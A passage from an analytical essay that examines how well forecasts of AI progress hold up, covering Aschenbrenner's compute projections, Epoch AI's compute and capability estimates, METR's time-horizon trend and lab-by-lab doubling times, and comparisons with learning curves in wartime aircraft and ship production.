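Until about the middle of 2024, other companies mostly got to GPT-4's level with GPT-4's order of compute. Aschenbrenner puts GPT-4 and Google's Gemini both at around 90% on MMLU, the exam questions on which DeepMind had compared Chinchilla and Gopher. These are some of Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Main basis |
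|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 | Hardware and length of run |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.4 | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.8 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.8 | Parameters and tokens |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 | Company's remarks on cost |
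| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 22 | Hardware and length of run |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7 | Comparison with earlier models |

The figure for Claude 3 Opus is not independent evidence, because the method behind it assumes that similar scores mean similar compute. Epoch AI tested that assumption on models whose compute it knew, repeatedly holding some out and predicting their compute from their scores. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. At Aschenbrenner's pace of one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, that is an error of about four months, which is good enough for a forecast of this kind. The largest error among the named models was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that used less than a quarter of the compute its scores implied.

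In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted the relation between compute and benchmark scores on eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, then used it to predict the improvement of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or better. The calculation assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, but OpenAI had revealed few details, and *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives that figure only as a possibility.

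By early 2025, though, similar ability no longer required similar compute. The Decoder noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5, a much larger model, in many areas. The top of Epoch AI's compute range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, below the bottom of the hardware estimate's range for GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a Claude model older than 3.7 Sonnet.

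Across the field, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while Aschenbrenner's trend implies about 18 times. Compute for the largest training runs did grow that fast, at about five times a year, but the resulting models weren't reliably the best. His compute forecast was therefore decent for the largest runs but poor for the most capable models.

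He had partly anticipated this. Because labs were now keeping their methods secret, he expected their approaches to diverge, some labs to progress faster than others, and open-source developers to find it much harder to compete. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026), which was partly written with AI, grades his prediction that open-source models would fade as his clearest miss.

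### Right date, wrong cause

A forecast can correctly predict when models will gain an ability but misidentify the cause. In June 2024, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts score about 80%. Aschenbrenner expected models to master it within a generation or two. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts this forecast as a success, with GPT-5 scoring 88.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3%. But GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, so growth in physical compute, which Aschenbrenner considered the largest contributor to past progress, probably explains little of the improvement.

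The cause of progress affects which companies can compete and when progress slows. If progress needs training runs 18 times larger, only companies with enormous budgets can keep up, but if it comes from a training method that costs a fraction of the original run, a rival can catch up as soon as it works out the method. Aschenbrenner expects a slowdown in the early 2030s, when companies can no longer multiply their spending. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. It judged in September 2025 that they couldn't continue this for much more than a year, because reasoning training would soon take up most of their compute budget.

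Aschenbrenner's defence is that his forecast never depended on one way of improving models. He counted effective compute, which includes better algorithms, and warned readers against imagining the models of 2027 as a larger ChatGPT. The total can even be made to reach his forecast. A leading model from autumn 2025 with three times GPT-4's compute accounts for half an order of magnitude. Two and a half years of better algorithms at his rate add 1.25 orders of magnitude, and the tenfold saving from reasoning methods adds 1, for a total of 2.75. He forecast 2.5 for the same period.

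That defence conflicts with Aschenbrenner's original accounting, which put step-by-step reasoning under unhobbling, on top of the sum. Without step-by-step reasoning, the total is 1.75, well short of the forecast. If forecasters may count any improvement as effective compute after the fact, the total will always match the progress people observe, and no result could show that the forecast was wrong about the cause. A proper test requires a measurement of algorithmic efficiency that doesn't depend on the models it is supposed to explain, but Aschenbrenner himself says the leading labs have stopped publishing the data for one.

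### Three models and a school-age scale

The estimated relationship between compute and ability is based on three models from one company, OpenAI, which also chose which models got a new whole number in their names. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5 that OpenAI released under a lesser name. A trend line through GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 may therefore include only the attempts that went well, which would be selection on the outcome.

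The vertical axis, which measures ability in school stages, is weaker still. Lawfare calls the comparison between GPT-4 and a bright high-school student the essay's first leap of faith. GPT-4 could pass the exams, but by Aschenbrenner's own account it couldn't work alone on a project for a day, which many teenagers can. School stages come in order, but there is no agreed distance between them, so equal steps in compute needn't produce equal steps in schooling. He jokes that AI is growing up at three times the speed of a child. On that scale, four more years would turn a 17-year-old into a 29-year-old, but age predicts ability much less well among adults than among children, so the scale becomes unreliable where the forecast begins.

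AI may still be able to do a researcher's work by the end of 2027, but OpenAI's first three steps are weak evidence for that date, and missing compute figures make it hard to find better evidence. Epoch AI's list of large models has no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its method of working back from scores doesn't apply to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but it is hard to infer much about any one model from a company's total. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments and a much smaller share to final training runs. Even if developers disclosed all their figures, it would be unclear whether the compute of a large model that writes training data for a smaller one should count towards the smaller model's total.

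## The time-horizon trend and the companies behind it

METR's time horizon avoids two of the problems with Aschenbrenner's graph. It needs no estimate of training compute, and it measures ability in minutes of human work, so "twice as long" has a definite meaning. For the first five years of the trend, every point on the line was an OpenAI model, although people usually describe it as a trend in AI as a whole.

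### How METR builds the measure

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a second or two. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

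Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose length METR's researchers estimated. Leaving out the failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because people failed more than half of their attempts at many of these tasks.

Each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

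p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same logistic curve that Epoch AI uses. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. With β at 0.86 and natural logarithms, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 36% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks. The 12-minute figure is typical of METR's data, in which 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

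METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the original study, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The slope of this line is more reliable than its height. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so the length of a model's measured horizon could depend heavily on who is timed. But if that error is constant, it hardly affects a forecast. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, halving the horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

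### Who set the records

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, list the 15 models that set records in METR's data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Claude Opus 4.5 took the record soon afterwards, which makes 16:

| Release dates | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to May 2024 | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 (November 2023 version), GPT-4o | none | none |
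| June 2024 to November 2025 | o1-preview, o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4 |

The much-quoted doubling time of seven months depends on the three oldest models, OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Without them, the doubling time is shorter. METR's early work covered only models from 2023 onwards, which gave too few results to support a forecast, so METR wrote 66 very short tasks that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had some chance of doing. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest models still available.

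OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the list partly because METR tested their models first, and the original study included no others. METR posts new results on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its update log lists no Google model before Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, although Google DeepMind had twice held the record on Epoch AI's index by then. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

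xAI's place in the table is shaky too. On METR's first set of tasks, Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes and o3 had 94. METR later raised o3 to 121 minutes on a new set and didn't retest Grok 4, so it's unclear whether xAI ever really had the record.

### Is Anthropic's horizon growing faster than OpenAI's?

METR (2026) published the new set, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks. The simplest way to get a doubling time for one company is to take two of its models and divide the days between them by the number of doublings, log<sub>2</sub>(h<sub>2</sub>/h<sub>1</sub>):

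| | First model (95% interval) | Last model (95% interval) | Days | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023: 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) | GPT-5, August 2025: 214 min (117 to 480) | 877 | 5.9 | 148 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 60 min (32 to 106) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: 320 min (170 to 729) | 273 | 2.4 | 113 days |

Anthropic's apparent lead of about a quarter depends on which version of GPT-4 OpenAI's trend starts from, so this comparison can't show that Anthropic is quicker. The November 2023 version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the original's. Starting from that version leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely changed, and shortens OpenAI's doubling time to 109 days, slightly less than Anthropic's.

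The two pairs also cover different periods. METR finds that the record has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's pair falls entirely within the faster period, while OpenAI's includes the slower year before it.

METR's first set of tasks allows a fairer comparison over roughly the same 18 months. OpenAI's time horizon rose from 9.2 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 173 minutes with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Anthropic's rose from 18 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 289 minutes with Opus 4.5. Both work out to a doubling time of 131 days. Such a close match is a coincidence, but these figures show no sign that one company is improving faster than the other.

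The uncertainty in each horizon could hide a real difference between the companies in either direction. The ends of the intervals that imply the slowest growth give a doubling time of 215 days for OpenAI and 401 for Anthropic, and those that imply the fastest growth give 107 and 61. These ranges are too wide, because the same tasks produce much of the error in both horizons and some of it cancels. A proper test would repeatedly resample the tasks and recalculate both companies' doubling times on each sample.

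The choice of tasks alone can create a gap between developers' doubling times. On the first set of tasks, the same two OpenAI models gave a doubling time of 188 days, 40 more than on the new set. Anthropic's pair gave 115 days, only two more. The older results make Anthropic look much further ahead on speed of progress than the new ones do, although the models are the same.

Testing conditions don't affect every company's models equally. When METR switched to new evaluation software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower than they had on the old system, while the time-horizon estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164 on the same tasks. In the original study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on getting the best performance out of o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models.

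Anthropic's fast result also depends heavily on its last model. On the first set of tasks, more than half of its doublings between February and November 2025 came in the final eight weeks, between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Without Opus 4.5, the calculated doubling time would have been 193 days, or about 147 with the newer software.

Even if the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the table were real, it would matter less than the choice between the long-run trend and the recent one. A horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 would grow to one working month (167 hours) by June 2027 at Anthropic's doubling time and by late November 2027 at OpenAI's. At METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019, 196 days, it would take until the summer of 2028.

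### What the record leaves out

METR has also tested models from Chinese developers, adding DeepSeek-R1 to its results in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. None of them set a record, so they don't affect the trend line, and METR's doubling time would be the same if DeepSeek's models had stopped improving after R1.

The January 2026 update narrowed the evidence further. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because models far from the frontier were unlikely to change the trend. That makes sense for measuring the frontier. But METR listed horizons on both the old and new task sets for only seven models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a trend fitted to such models can't show how quickly the rest of the field is progressing.

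Using only record-setting models can also steepen the trend line. Models whose measurements are too high by chance are more likely to set records, and the line steepens if this inflates later records by a larger percentage than earlier ones. Later records had more chances to be inflated this way, because METR's data has only one model a year in 2019 and 2020, while by 2025 several companies' models were competing for each record.

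If five models are equally good and each measured horizon has an independent random error of about 20%, the one that scores highest will look about 26% better than it is, which is a third of a doubling. If only the last model in a trend has that advantage, a true doubling time of 148 days would appear as 140 days over OpenAI's 877-day period, and a true 113 days would appear as 99 over Anthropic's 273-day period. The bias is small over several years but can matter over a few months, the timescale on which people are most likely to announce that progress has sped up.

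### Has the curve started to flatten?

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data fits an S-curve (a sigmoid) at least as well as an exponential. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. They fitted one to the 15 record-setting models and put the inflection at 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest progress was already over. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

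That comparison is less impressive than it looks. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon in minutes and scored both curves in minutes. On that scale, a 20% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about a thousand times as much as a 20% error for GPT-4. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters to METR's two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curve only on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

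METR's general objection to S-curves is that the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, and the fitted curve's inflection is in June 2025. The record was 94 minutes in April and 109 in July, so the curve must have passed roughly 100 minutes in June, which puts its ceiling at around 200. The next model, Opus 4.5, isn't among the 15 and exceeded that ceiling, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks.

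Opus 4.5's result couldn't settle the matter alone, because its interval went down to 110 minutes. The result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is much stronger evidence against the S-curve. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put an early version at 16 hours or more in 2026, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the S-curve's ceiling. The result doesn't help much in choosing between the exponentials, though, because five months after Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 196 days would give a horizon of about nine hours and one of 89 days would give about 17, both inside the interval.

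Ge and colleagues' other model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model's ability and one for reasoning. The base-ability curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough arrives.

METR's seven-month doubling trend would have taken the time horizon from Opus 4.5's 289 minutes to about ten hours by June 2026. If reasoning was then halfway to its ceiling and base ability had levelled off, the horizon could double only once more, to about 20 hours. But Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that METR's November results put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the record still doubling every 3.6 months. METR used new tasks for these results, so the levels aren't strictly comparable,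 but there's no sign of the predicted plateau.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, gave another, less specific forecast of a slowdown. It put growth at about tenfold a year and forecast that this would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't started by November.

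The idea of separate technologies is still useful for judging forecasts built on one company's record. The next technique after reasoning could come from any developer. Extrapolating the combined record implicitly assumes that some developer will find it in time, which is a safer assumption than that one particular company will.

### Models have outgrown the tasks

The January task set was soon too easy. Of its 228 tasks, 31 were eight hours or longer, and only five were 16 hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

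A shortage of hard tasks affects the leading companies most, because their models are near the limit. METR had this problem with the first set of tasks. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes METR's original interval for that model, 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR didn't believe the upper figure reflected what Opus could do, but said it had too few long tasks to rule that figure out. If two companies have models above the limit, the data can't reliably show which is ahead or which is improving faster.

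The trend also depends on the kind of work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from time estimates that were too short for the easiest problems. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. A company strong in one domain could therefore look years ahead or behind depending on the tasks.

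On 20 November 2026, METR tried to address some of these limits by publishing results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

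Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. METR's original tasks were all of this kind, so the companies' results on them may have improved at similar rates partly because the same training method works at every company. Choosing a research direction is much harder to score, which may be one reason Naam found shorter horizons on companies' real work. The steady trend among record-setting models is good evidence of the length of checkable software tasks the best model can complete, but much weaker evidence that any given company will soon be able to automate its own research.

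## Tests that predict one producer from the others

To test whether one company's record predicts its rivals' results, a forecaster can set those results aside, predict them from the company's record and measure the error. An economist did something close to this for aircraft factories in the 1940s. The nearest equivalents for AI developers mostly involve easier predictions.

### Aircraft factories

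The hundredth aircraft of a given model takes far less labour to build than the first. In 1936, the engineer T. P. Wright published a formula for the decline:

Y = aX<sup>b</sup>

Wright's formula is Y = aX<sup>b</sup>, where X is the number of aircraft built so far, Y is the average labour per aircraft, a is the labour for the first one, and b is a negative number. Each time the total built doubles, the average is multiplied by 2<sup>b</sup>. In Wright's data b was −0.322, so each doubling cut the average by 20%. If b were the same at every factory, anyone could forecast a new factory's average labour per aircraft from the labour its first one took.

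*Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (Alchian 1963) tested the accuracy of such forecasts on data from 22 airframe factories. Alchian had finished the work by 1949, but publication was delayed because the data were classified. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno 1967), a US Air Force officer's thesis, summarises the results. A curve for the whole industry, or for one type of aircraft such as bombers, predicted the labour for the first 1,000 aircraft with an average error of 25%, compared with 22% for a curve fitted to the manufacturer's own past performance.

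A manufacturer's own history was therefore barely a better predictor than everyone else's. Both errors were large, and the industry curve did nearly as well partly because the manufacturer's own history predicted so poorly. The small difference gives only limited support for applying one company's record to another.

Billon (1960), in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*, found that rates of improvement differed among firms making similar products. In American shipyards during the Second World War, each doubling of output cut the labour per ship by between 10% and 26%, and this rate varied more among yards building the same kind of ship than between kinds of ship. After five doublings, the slowest-improving yard would need 59% of its original labour per ship and the fastest 22%.

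A company's own rate of improvement also changes as production matures. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022), which draws on Johnstone's experience in military aircraft, describes labour falling slowly while engineers are still changing the design, steeply once production gets going, and less steeply after the easy problems are solved. In its made-up example, each doubling of cumulative output cuts labour per aircraft by 26% up to the hundredth aircraft and by 10% after that. A single line through all 300 aircraft fits well, with an R² of 0.925, but a forecaster who extended the trend of the first 100 would underestimate the labour for the last one by 27%.

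Johnstone also cites a 2008 finding by Fox and colleagues that forecasts of later aircraft from earlier ones are off by about 25% even under the best conditions, with one factory, large batches and an almost unchanged product. The last condition doesn't hold for AI developers, who change their product with every release.

### How quickly forecasts go wrong

A hindcast is a forecast made from data up to a past date and scored against what followed. Researchers can repeat this from many dates to measure, without waiting for new data, how fast errors grow. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) did this with cost data for 53 technologies.

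In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount μ each year plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then extends that average τ years ahead. The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, which adds τK² to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which adds τ²K²/m. The total is

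variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so a short record does the most damage to long forecasts. For the five imaginary labs in the earlier example, whose luck had a standard deviation of about three points a year, the formula gives these typical errors, in points:

| Years ahead | 2-year record | 5-year record | 10-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
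| 1 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Farmer and Lafond also let part of one year's shock carry over into the next, which makes the long-range errors larger. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and for the forecast horizon, the errors from very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution. The rates of improvement did not generalise in this way, and each forecast used the technology's own history.

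The formula also shows when to use the average rate of many other labs instead of the lab's own. With that average, the second term becomes τ²V, where V is the variance of lasting growth rates across labs, so the average is better if V is smaller than K²/m. For a two-year record and luck of three points a year, this means the standard deviation of the labs' true rates must be below 2.1 points a year. A ten-year record lowers the limit to 0.9. The case for using other labs' rates is therefore stronger for a young company than for an old one. In Alchian's data, a producer's own rate and the average of the others were almost equally accurate.

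### One dimension, and a smaller one for Claude

Estimating V for AI developers requires a common scale, and a common scale makes sense only if different benchmarks mostly agree. Principal component analysis is a way to check. Suppose a table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After subtracting each benchmark's average, a researcher gives every benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores:

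z = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

The squared weights must sum to 1. The first principal component is the set of weights that makes z vary most from model to model. The second does the same with the remaining variation, and so on. A component's share is the variance of its z divided by the total variance of all the benchmarks.

If two benchmarks have equal variance and a positive correlation of r, the first principal component is their sum, which accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variance, and the second is their difference. If one benchmark tests coding and the other mathematics, the sum measures how good a model is overall and the difference shows which subject it is better at.

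Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this to the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. All its weights were positive and of similar size, so it was close to a plain average. (Researchers have also found one dominant dimension in data on past societies.)

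The second component was much smaller. Epoch AI compared it with the components of random data of the same shape and called it only borderline significant. Tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task had positive weights, while tests of vision and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This matches Anthropic's focus on coding, though the component could just as well be named after OpenAI if the signs were reversed.

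The large first component has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a developer that improves one underlying ability gets better at every task. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The benchmark table would look much the same either way. The Claude dimension is a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

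Which is right matters for forecasting one lab from another. In the deep world, a rise in one lab's coding scores is evidence about the method it used, and that method should improve other skills at any lab that copies it. In the contingent world, a rival that copies Anthropic's coding work gets better at coding, but a forecast of its mathematics has to start with its spending on mathematics.

In a separate comparison of 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI gives both numbers), Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If every pair among 15 benchmarks had an ordinary correlation of 0.73, the first component would account for about 75% of the variance, well above the half it accounts for in the larger table. The larger table had many gaps, which Epoch AI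 filled using the scores of similar models, and its analysis used the sizes of the differences between scores as well as their order. One dimension summarises benchmark scores well, but how well depends on which table is analysed.

Much of this agreement could come from release dates. METR's time-horizon results include models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI points out that models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Two labs whose models improve at very different rates can both contribute to a strong first component, as long as both improve. A dominant dimension therefore makes labs comparable, but it does not show that they progress at the same speed.

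### Hindcasts of the frontier and of two labs

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI and use it for forecasting. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On their scale, which has different units from the ECI, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

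To test the forecast, Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They had deliberately chosen the worst starting date, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so a slight miss is a respectable result. However, they tested the forecast against the frontier as a whole rather than any individual lab.

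The scores that Ho and colleagues list for well-known models allow a small hindcast of individual labs. In the middle of 2024, OpenAI's latest model on the list was GPT-4o and Anthropic's was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's gain since GPT-4 works out at 0.15 units a year, and Anthropic's since Claude 2.0 at 0.43. Extending each lab from its latest model at each of these rates gives forecasts for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025:

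| Lab to predict | Rate taken from | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 1.90 | 2.51 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 2.17 | 2.51 | 0.34 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | 2.21 | 2.26 | 0.05 |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 1.94 | 2.26 | 0.32 |

Anthropic's record predicted OpenAI's progress better than OpenAI's own record did. Averaged over the two labs, predictions from a lab's own rate and from its rival's rate were equally accurate, with an error of 0.33, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace. The exact tie is a coincidence, but Alchian got the same kind of result. Anthropic had also been catching up from a lower starting point, so its rate was closer to OpenAI's later rate for reasons unrelated to reasoning models. With two labs and one date, this is more an illustration than a test. It also uses capability scores calculated with benchmark results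 that nobody had in 2024.

Forecasting a lab's level from its distance behind the leader may work better. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months of progress. Claude Opus 4 was almost level with OpenAI's o1, released five months earlier. Predicting that a lab would be where the leader was about five months before would have worked fairly well for labs this close together, but much less well for a lab outside the top group.

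Even these gaps depend on the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their single number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Short-term changes in the rate are even harder to detect. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of capability improvement, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. Detection took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up. But it also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulations with no change. An apparent acceleration at one lab over a few months is therefore weak evidence about that lab's future, and even weaker evidence about a rival's.

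### Leaving one lab out

In a leave-one-lab-out test, a researcher fits a model on all labs but one and measures the error on the lab left out. This is stricter than setting aside models at random. Ho and colleagues converted their capability scores into METR's time horizons, fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models and got an R² of 0.85. But a random split can put some of a lab's models in the fit and others in the test, so the fitted formula may already reflect that lab's habits.

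Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, left out whole labs. The paper collects two scores for each of 34 models from ten labs. One is SWE-bench Verified, and the other is GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set of PhD-level science questions. A straight line through all the models gives

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

with a correlation of 0.72. For each of the four labs with enough models, Amin refitted the line without that lab, then predicted each of its models' GPQA scores from their SWE-bench scores.

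The average error was 9.2 percentage points. That number needs a baseline. Suppose a forecaster ignored the SWE-bench scores and guessed, for every model from the missing lab, the average GPQA score of all the other labs' models. The scores in Amin's table give these errors:

| Lab left out | Models | Error using the line | Error using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Google | 5 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
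| DeepSeek | 4 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| Average | | 9.2 | 10.5 |

Using a model's coding score reduced the prediction error by 1.3 points on average. It helped modestly for OpenAI and Google but made the prediction worse for DeepSeek. Anthropic is the hardest to predict because its models tend to do worse on GPQA than expected from their coding scores, which fits Epoch AI's second component.

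The test uses one score of a finished model to predict another score of the same model, without reference to dates. To predict how good Anthropic's models would be a year later, a forecaster would first need their future SWE-bench scores, which can't be read off the line.

Even the correlation between the two scores comes largely from comparing strong models with weak ones. Among the 17 models in the table scoring above 74% on SWE-bench, it is only about 0.2. A narrow range lowers any correlation, but these are the models people most want to compare. Amin also fits a separate line for each lab and finds very different slopes. Ten more points on SWE-bench went with 11.5 more on GPQA at Google and 2.3 more at DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek slope comes from four models.

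The paper is a preprint by one author, who ran no evaluations and took most of the scores from the labs' own announcements. Some of its data look doubtful. The table gives DeepSeek-V3 a higher GPQA score than R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from the same base. Amin says every Google release is strong on GPQA for its coding ability, but the table puts Gemini 2.0 Flash 12 points below the line.

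Amin's check on newer models is also very easy to pass. Five models released after the data cutoff all fell within the 95% prediction interval, but that interval extends 16.2 points on either side of the line. For a model with 80% on SWE-bench, any GPQA score from 71% to 100% would pass. One of the five, GLM-5.1, has the same two scores as its predecessor GLM-5, which was in the original fit. The averages are probably good enough to show that labs have different profiles, but not to support the paper's more ambitious claims, which compare the labs' changes of emphasis to phase transitions in physics.

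### Scaling laws across model families

OpenAI and DeepMind each derived their scaling laws from models they had trained for the purpose. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 public models from many developers. Each family of models shared a training recipe and came in several sizes.

Their method has two steps. It first summarises a model's benchmark scores with a few principal components, S, and assumes that within a family f these rise with the logarithm of training compute C:

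S = θ<sub>f</sub> log C + ν<sub>f</sub>

It then predicts a harder task from S with the usual logistic curve:

score = σ(βS + α)

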